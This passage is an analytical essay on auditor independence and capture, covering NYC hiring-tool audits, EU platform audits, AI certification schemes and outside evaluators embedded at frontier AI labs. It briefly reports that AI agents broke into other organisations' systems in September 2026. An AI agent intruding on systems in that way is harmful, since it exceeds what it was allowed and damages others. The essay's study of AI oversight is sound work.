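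By that logic, a public body should examine the internal workings of the most advanced models, while private auditors could test many systems from the outside. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, comparable to staffing in nuclear safety. They suggest paying for this with a mix of public money and industry fees.

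Public auditors can also miss things, even when no company influences them. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy varied between demographic groups. It took an outside project, Gender Shades, to draw attention to the problem. Some systems turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

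The appointed option looks like the best fit for Merrow, because its software doesn't involve state secrets and many private auditors could learn to test it. A regulator could collect the fee, draw an auditor at random from those qualified to test hiring software, and pay somebody else to repeat some of the bias tests. A random draw would also reduce a weakness in the proposal to have California officials assign auditors, because an auditor couldn't win a particular client by pleasing an official. But officials would still decide who qualified for the pool. The people who repeat the tests would also need oversight, since Duflo and colleagues warn that they might eventually collude with the auditors.

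## Do audited firms change what they do?

An honest audit helps job applicants only if somebody acts on it. If an auditor correctly reports that Merrow's CV-scoring software favours men, Merrow can fix the software, but it can also withhold the report or stop selling in places that require an audit.

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is a poor way to measure the effect of audits, because firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and those with good products have less to fear from an auditor. Suppose 40 of 100 developers are careful and 60 are careless, and that 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones sell fair software. Suppose also that half of the careful developers get certified, but only a tenth of the careless ones do. Then 71% of the certified developers and 51% of the others would sell fair software, even if certification had changed nothing.

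An auditor with more applicants than it could handle could solve this problem by drawing lots to decide which firms it audited this year and which had to wait. Researchers would run the same CVs through every firm's software before the draw and again a year later. They would have to keep counting firms that won a place and then dropped out, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias. They should also measure the results themselves, since a more lenient auditor would make its clients look as if they had improved. Pollution fell in the Gujarat experiment, which met most of these conditions but compared better audits with worse ones rather than with no audits.

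### Certificates in other fields

When certification isn't assigned by lottery, researchers can compare certified firms over time with similar uncertified ones. David Levine and Michael Toffel did this for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Companies that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business afterwards, and the survivors' sales, workforces and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

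Matching accounts for differences that researchers can see, such as size and industry, but not for a company's plans to expand. A company with such plans may get certified because a large customer insists on it, so the growth figures could partly reflect those plans. The benefit to workers' safety was small, and Merrow's applicants have more in common with the workers than with the shareholders, because the applicants also bear the harm and don't buy the certificate.

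The results for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, are more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after they accounted for each facility's past record and its choice to seek certification. So certifying a management system can accompany a real reduction in harm, at least where the harm is measurable and a regulator already monitors it.

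Some firms get certified to a standard but apply little of it in practice. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China for *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006). How thoroughly these firms applied the quality standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely the customers checked and what the customers were likely to do about a breach. If a customer only asks whether a firm has a certificate, the firm has little reason to do more than get one.

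### New York's missing audits

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, so it should be the best place to see what AI audits change. Under Local Law 144, the employer must hire an independent auditor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes this auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the result. The city's rules also exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. That exclusion has no time limit, so it is stricter than ForHumanity's 12-month rule. A job with the employer or the vendor disqualifies the auditor only if it overlaps with the audit. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

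The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by race, ethnicity and sex. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

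The law also puts the duty on the deployer. If a New York supermarket used Merrow's software, it would have to publish the audit, but only Merrow could retrain the model. The supermarket could change the score it required, complain to Merrow or buy different software.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the employers' hiring tools. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

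The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. The employer decides whether the tool does this, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks it is exempt, is still looking for an auditor or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

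Some employers seem to hide results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then didn't post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups and then took it down before the students began looking.

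An employer with a bad audit result may find it cheapest not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If replacing the tool would cost $100,000 and the employer thought it had a 2% chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about $11,000. Replacing the tool would be cheaper only if the chance of that fine were above about 18%. Publishing the result would avoid the fine but give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

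### Did the tools change?

A count of published audits doesn't show how many employers acted on them. An employer may have read its audit, replaced the tool and published nothing, while another could publish an audit every year without changing anything.

Wright and colleagues found the clearest change at one employer, which used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. This protected New York applicants from any bias in the software, but not from bias in the people who replaced it, and applicants elsewhere gained nothing. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

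Comparing successive audits would help show whether tools improve. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine such ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 30 ratios, each with that same small chance of being low, about half of all audits would include at least one low ratio.

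Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool.

Even a clear change in the ratio can be misleading. In the invented example below, the software advances 80% of the men and 60% of the women who apply to work on the tills, and 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply to be managers. These rates are the same in both years, and only the mix of applicants changes.

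| Applicants advanced | Men, year 1 | Women, year 1 | Men, year 2 | Women, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Till staff | 32 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Managers | 18 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women's impact ratio, both jobs | | 0.88 | | 0.73 |

Women do badly in each job, with ratios of 0.75 and 0.67, yet the combined figure for the first year looks acceptable. That figure drops sharply in the second year, although nobody changed the software. If the years were reversed, Merrow could advertise an improvement. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because the guidance's example appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers.

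Missing data adds more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how far this could move each result. If a tool advanced *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants were of unknown background, the group's true selection rate would lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

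The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, while the upper limit assumes that it advanced them all. In the earlier example with 40 of 100 women, 50 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 27% to 60%, and its ratio to the men's 50% anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. Assuming instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones lowers the share to 28%.

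The law allows "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and a few audits used scores from a random number generator, which hardly tested the tool at all. With enough random scores, the ratios would tend to be close to 1 however biased the real tool was, so an employer could fix its software completely and see no difference in the audit results.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

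The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

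On those figures, the department noticed at most about 6% of the problems in the audits it looked at. That is well below the 18% at which replacing the tool became cheaper than keeping quiet, and most employers weren't among the 32. But the 17 problems were possible breaches of the law's requirements, so they don't show how many of the companies had biased tools or left them unchanged.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could reveal tools that employers had wrongly treated as exempt. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among developments employers should know about in August 2026. If enforcement does become stricter, the number of published audits should rise, and some of the new ones should show worse results than those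 employers have published willingly. A fall in the average ratio would then suggest that the law was working better.

### Big platforms get their second report

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act avoid some of these problems. The largest platforms can't exempt themselves, and they must publish the audit and a report on what they did in response. The first reports appeared in late 2024 and the second round a year later, so readers can compare the two rounds.

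In the first round, KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of 19 services. An adverse opinion means the service did not comply overall, and a qualified opinion means it complied apart from stated exceptions. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

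Overall opinions are a coarse measure, since a platform can comply with most of its obligations and still get a negative one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) also counted the opinions on individual obligations. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The table shows the share of negative opinions on some of the obligations that changed most.

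| What the platform must do | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported, and how to challenge the decision | 15% | 43% |
| Handle those reports properly | 36% | 14% |
| Explain to users why it restricted their content | 26% | 5% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
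| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

Some of this probably reflects real changes. Platforms added points of contact and support for more languages, and several stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether. A European Commission official told MLex that the first audits had been done "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. But the Commission had also sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million. Any of these might have persuaded a platform to change without an audit. KPMG says there is little evidence so far that the platforms' quick fixes will last.

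The two rounds also covered different platforms, because four services were first audited in the second. Those four can't explain the whole rise in the first row, since 43% is about nine of 21 platforms. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, but this may overstate its decline. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted each one as an opinion on every obligation in the article.

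### X changes its auditor

The improvement in X's figures had little to do with its conduct. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on systemic risk, the part of the law that requires platforms to assess and reduce dangers such as those to public health and elections. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected these risks, and that it couldn't produce the assessment it claimed to have made of the risks from its use of data.

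X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same obligations and might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. In the second round, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations, which would look like progress if the effect of audits were measured by counting negative opinions.

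The case illustrates q, the chance that an auditor loses a client by reporting honestly. But nearly all of the 19 original services received some negative findings, and only two, X and AliExpress, changed auditors, so auditors evidently don't always lose a client over a negative finding. Most may have kept their clients because their criticism mostly concerned problems that platforms could easily fix, whereas FTI had criticised how X dealt with the risks of its main product.

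### Easy to fix on paper

Three of the Big Four accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that traditional auditors might weaken the law's ambitions by applying their own standard methods. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, thinks the audits were weak and gives examples that are hard to reconcile with the Commission official's praise.

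The criteria for EY's audit of Facebook were mostly the text of the law, plus Meta's own definitions of vague words. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints, for example, as within 72 hours. If Meta had chosen 96 hours and EY had accepted that, Facebook could have handled complaints more slowly without getting a worse audit opinion. A scheme owner that writes its own criteria, as ForHumanity does, can prevent this by setting the time limit itself.

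EY also skipped 14 provisions for Facebook because of Commission investigations. Holznagel found no legal basis for this and pointed out that FTI audited X's handling of systemic risk in the same situation. He saw little sign that auditors had tested the platforms extensively, for instance by submitting large numbers of complaints. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option to avoid profiling didn't stay switched on, but EY didn't mention this as a problem.

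Better audit results may not mean that a platform has changed what it does, and this matters most for algorithms. KPMG found no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round of audits, whereas 13% to 25% were negative in the first. But in its first report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It did check that YouTube's public description of its recommendations matched the documentation and code. A platform can improve its result on such a check by rewriting the description, without changing what it recommends.

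Albert makes a similar point about risk assessments. The law requires one before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when an assessment is needed, but none of the three said that a particular launch should have had one. The platforms could follow that advice fully without assessing any more features.

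### What would count as evidence for AI certificates?

Certificates under licensed AI criteria are harder to study than these public audits, because much of the change may happen in private before the audit begins. BABL AI, for example, asks prospective clients whether they have tested their tools enough to qualify, and gives guidance to those that need more preparation. A client might find and fix a serious bias at this stage, then pass easily. The published report would not show the improvement, so a researcher who measured only from the start of the audit would conclude that it had no effect.

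BABL AI's case study doesn't report how many clients received each of its possible verdicts ("Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail"), what it asked them to fix, or whether they did. Outsiders could learn a good deal from this information, and publishing it would take little effort. BABL AI also concedes that companies can hide problems or alter test results without its auditors noticing, so some of the fixes it recorded might not be real.

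A researcher might struggle to find a large enough sample, because ForHumanity has so few licensees and there is no compulsory public list of firms certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose certification reduced the share of developers with biased software from 50% to 30%, a large effect. A study of 20 certified and 20 uncertified developers would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if certification were assigned at random. It would need more than 90 developers in each group to have an 80% chance.

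The small study would probably find nothing even if certificates worked very well, so a null result wouldn't show that they don't work. To show that they have little or no effect, researchers would need a study large enough to rule out a useful improvement. With 1,000 developers in each group, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, and a difference close to zero would be evidence against the scheme.

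## Can the industry capture the scheme itself?

A false pass helps Merrow for a year. If Merrow and its competitors instead persuaded the scheme owner to drop the criterion that their software fails, they could all pass every year and no auditor would have to lie. A back-check wouldn't reveal anything, because the second auditor would apply the same weakened criteria.

Companies also have more reason to help write the criteria than the people the criteria are meant to protect. Suppose that dropping one bias test saved each of 50 developers $20,000 a year and cost 100,000 job applicants $30 each. The applicants would lose $3 million in total, while the developers would save only $1 million. But a developer might well pay someone to spend a week arguing about the draft to save $20,000, while an applicant is unlikely to give up a weekend to save $30.

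### A charity that depends on its licensees

ForHumanity describes its criteria as "considerate of corporate wisdom, but impervious to corporate dilution". This claim has some support. ForHumanity is a charity, so it has no shareholders who want higher sales. Its rules require it to be independent of auditors and consultants, and it draws on more than 1,500 contributors. Once a government has approved a set of criteria, ForHumanity can't soften them on its own.

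Having many contributors protects the scheme less than it seems to, because the protection depends on who attends when the group discusses an expensive criterion. An open process also admits people who work for developers, and they may be able to attend meetings during working hours.

ForHumanity's licence fees also give it a financial interest in how many companies its licensees certify. A licensee owes fees only when it is paid, so ForHumanity earns little from a licence that nobody uses. In the small scheme imagined earlier, the owner received a tenth of the fees from 40 audits at $50,000 each. If 12 of the 40 companies switched to a rival scheme that left out a costly bias test, the owner would lose $60,000 of its $200,000 income. It could keep the test and cut its staff, or drop the test and describe the change as a response to the market.

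Fees don't always push a scheme's owner towards fewer requirements. ForHumanity often makes a company hold several certificates, because it sees no sense in certifying compliance with the EU AI Act while ignoring data protection law. That's reasonable, but each extra certificate may bring in another fee. An owner paid per certificate would earn the most from many certificates that were all fairly easy to get. The number of criteria is therefore a poor measure of how strict a scheme is.

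The manual is much less strict about influence from governments. ForHumanity says it supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that doesn't recognise the principle. If Merrow sold its software in such a country, a ForHumanity certificate there might not show whether the software treated women fairly. ForHumanity argues that elected officials should settle such questions, but not every government is elected. The policy would also reward an industry that lobbied the government instead of the charity.

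It would help readers look for capture if every scheme owner published a record of changes to its criteria, with the name and employer of whoever proposed each one. ForHumanity says its deliberations are transparent and that it sends changes directly to its licensees and certified auditors. Readers would also need to know how often changes had made the audit easier, and for whom.

### Competing labels on timber

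Forestry is the best-known case of competition between certification schemes. Environmental groups and some timber companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The American forest industry's trade association soon started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which at first let companies report on themselves.

*Governing Through Markets* (2004), by Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom, describes two ways a scheme can win over reluctant companies: it can change its rules to suit them, or it can get their customers to put pressure on them. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) did some of both. It allowed its label on products that mixed certified wood with other wood, because manufacturers struggled to find enough certified wood. Meanwhile, activists campaigned against retailers, and in 1999 Home Depot promised to favour certified wood.

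The SFI moved in the other direction by introducing independent audits and later separating from the trade association. Competition therefore put pressure on the stricter scheme to relax but also made the weaker one look more like its rival. The second effect depended on campaigners who knew the difference between the labels and on large retailers that could be embarrassed.

Hiring software has few such campaigners so far. If the supermarket only asks Merrow for "an AI certificate", Merrow will probably choose the cheapest scheme. A lenient competing scheme has less to offer Merrow if the supermarket names the scheme it wants or specifies the tests Merrow must pass.

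### A market in regulators

A government could limit this kind of competition by deciding which private schemes to recognize. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

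The regulators would compete to find the cheapest or least disruptive way to reach the required outcome. They could pay more than the civil service and change their methods without waiting for a new law. A lenient regulator would attract clients for a while, but the government would withdraw its licence if those clients caused too much harm.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored California's SB 813 for similar reasons. The law that passed is a weak version of the idea, because companies don't have to use an IVO and the state doesn't set a maximum rate of harm.

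The main difficulty with regulatory markets is that the government has to notice when a regulator is failing. Suppose a strict regulator and a lax one each have five clients, and each client's chance of a serious accident in a year is 1% under the strict regulator and 5% under the lax one. After three years, the strict regulator has an 86% chance of having had no serious accidents among its clients, but the lax one still has a 46% chance. The government would often have to wait much longer to tell them apart, which would be irresponsible if an accident might kill thousands of people.

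The supervisor could instead examine how the regulators worked, but then it would need many of the experts whose scarcity was a reason for using private regulators. Revoking a regulator's licence might also be awkward if it served most of the large developers and no other regulator could take them on. Public supervision therefore helps only if the supervisor has its own staff and can manage without any one regulator.

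Clark's employer would have been one of the regulated companies, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A list of a law's supporters doesn't show why each company supports it. A company may do so because it has weakened the law, because it already complies and wants its competitors to bear the same cost, or because it thinks customers will trust a product more if outsiders have checked it.

Changes to the text of a bill are better evidence. An early draft of SB 813 gave certified models legal protection, which developers had an obvious reason to like, so capture does not easily explain why the legislature dropped it. But dropping AB 1405's 12-month ban on taking jobs with audited companies helped both auditors and developers. Neither change shows who asked for it, but an investigator could pursue that specific question for each.

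### Auditors who need permission to look

Merrow's auditor can find other clients, and another auditor can learn to test Merrow's software. Both are harder with the most advanced models because few companies build them, few outsiders know how to examine them, and outsiders can't see much without the developer's permission.

That permission is valuable even to an auditor that takes no money. A non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour needs access to dangerous AI. If it lost that access, it would lose its influence, its most interesting research and perhaps some of its donors. In the earlier inequality, V includes the value of all these, so refusing the developer's fee doesn't reduce V to zero.

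A limit on the share of income an auditor may get from one client would also work badly here. With a 15% limit, an auditor whose only income was audit fees would need at least seven clients, but only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

The auditors and developers also come from the same small community. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) dates the institute to January 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had advised Transluce, another evaluator. Dattani also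 co-founded AIUC. Bak-Coleman adds that much of the field grew with donations from effective altruists, who worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

These links don't all favour developers. Someone who left a laboratory because it ignored safety may be its harshest critic, and former employees know where to look for problems. A shared background is more likely to affect which risks evaluators consider worth testing. Donors who worry about AI escaping human control may pay for many tests of that and few of biased hiring software. That would be capture by a school of thought, and it could happen even if every evaluator were honest about the laboratories.

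### Plans for better auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would check the companies' claims about safety and security using confidential information about models, the training process, computing power and managers' decisions.

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies in the near term. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, even an independent auditor would therefore have to take some of the company's claims on trust.

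Their remedies for conflicts of interest are familiar from other industries:

- Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships.
- Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for an easy auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction.
- Someone would urgently look for ways to pay auditors that made them less dependent on their clients.
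- A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee them, with the government approving its standards.

The last of these would rely heavily on one body, and the PCAOB itself has faced considerable political pressure. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and AIUC, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became common. Apart from Brundage, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. Their expertise is the reason to consult them, but auditors can capture rules too, for example by making the qualifications so demanding that nobody new can enter.

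One alternative to direct payment is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the developers pay into one started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An auditor would then depend less on any single developer. But if the developers also controlled the fund, an auditor that annoyed one of them might worry about offending them all, so someone else should decide who gets the money.

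### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. It requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish it with their results.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has many gaps. It includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

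According to Bak-Coleman, one of the people who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist still recorded "No". He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently didn't hide the discussions. Disclosure lets readers discount the result. AB 1405 goes further and, from 2029, will forbid anyone to negotiate a job with a company while taking part in a covered audit of it.

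Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule on control mentions the developer but not its competitors. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't forbid the work on that ground. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A competitor's money might make an assessor too harsh instead of too lenient, but that would still make the assessment less trustworthy.

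The remaining problem is that evaluators depend on developers for access. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited to do the next one. No disclosure form could, because everyone in the field has this interest. A legal right to access would do more. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed draft EU rules that would cover access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and whatever access the developer gives its own employees. The European Commission would hold this power, so an evaluator working for it wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the developer to see the model.

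### Evaluators move in

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Within days, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The document calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and no other significant business with the developer. It also says developers should be able to delay or remove information only for narrow reasons, such as security and privacy.

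OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. They included time for the developer to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which waiting can't fix.

Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position.

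On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the top tier. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table compares some of the terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
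|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's tests of them | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and nothing on unreleased models may appear |
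| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to what the evaluators had asked for. OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee level" access, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also noted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

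### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it?

Anthropic and OpenAI each picked their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who come to its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security and confidentiality is sensible, but a developer that can reject individuals could use those grounds to keep out the most awkward ones. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasises this power (the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI).

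Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, while non-profits in its pilots would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which appears to be the kind of commercial tie that the evaluators' letter ruled out. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should have no shares in the developer and no funding from it, a condition that Accenture could hardly meet.

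Non-profits can raise large sums from sources other than fees. METR said in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore depends less on fees than almost any commercial auditor, but it still needs Anthropic to give it access.

Nothing in the announced terms seems to protect an evaluator if the developer decides not to rehire it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Since the six-week pilot starts in early December, Transluce will probably be negotiating the terms of the larger assessment while it finishes its report on the pilot. It has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least makes it harder for OpenAI to punish it without the public noticing.

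A proposed safeguard for trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on the laboratories they assess. According to Reuters, the parties discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, each would have a single client and would lose the protection an auditor gets from having others.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Under its terms, Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI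 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

There is also evidence against capture in at least one case. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the reasoning and the survey behind it. METR kept Anthropic as a client despite the bad review. That autumn, it reviewed two sections of the next report and got deeper access than any of Anthropic's other evaluators.

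One case can't show how a developer would react to a finding that delayed a profitable model. Criticism of a report's reasoning is embarrassing, but the company can answer it with a better report. Anthropic was also under public pressure in September to prove that it welcomed outsiders, so dropping its best-known critic would have hurt the company more than usual. The access is still voluntary, and Anthropic could narrow it when the pressure fades.
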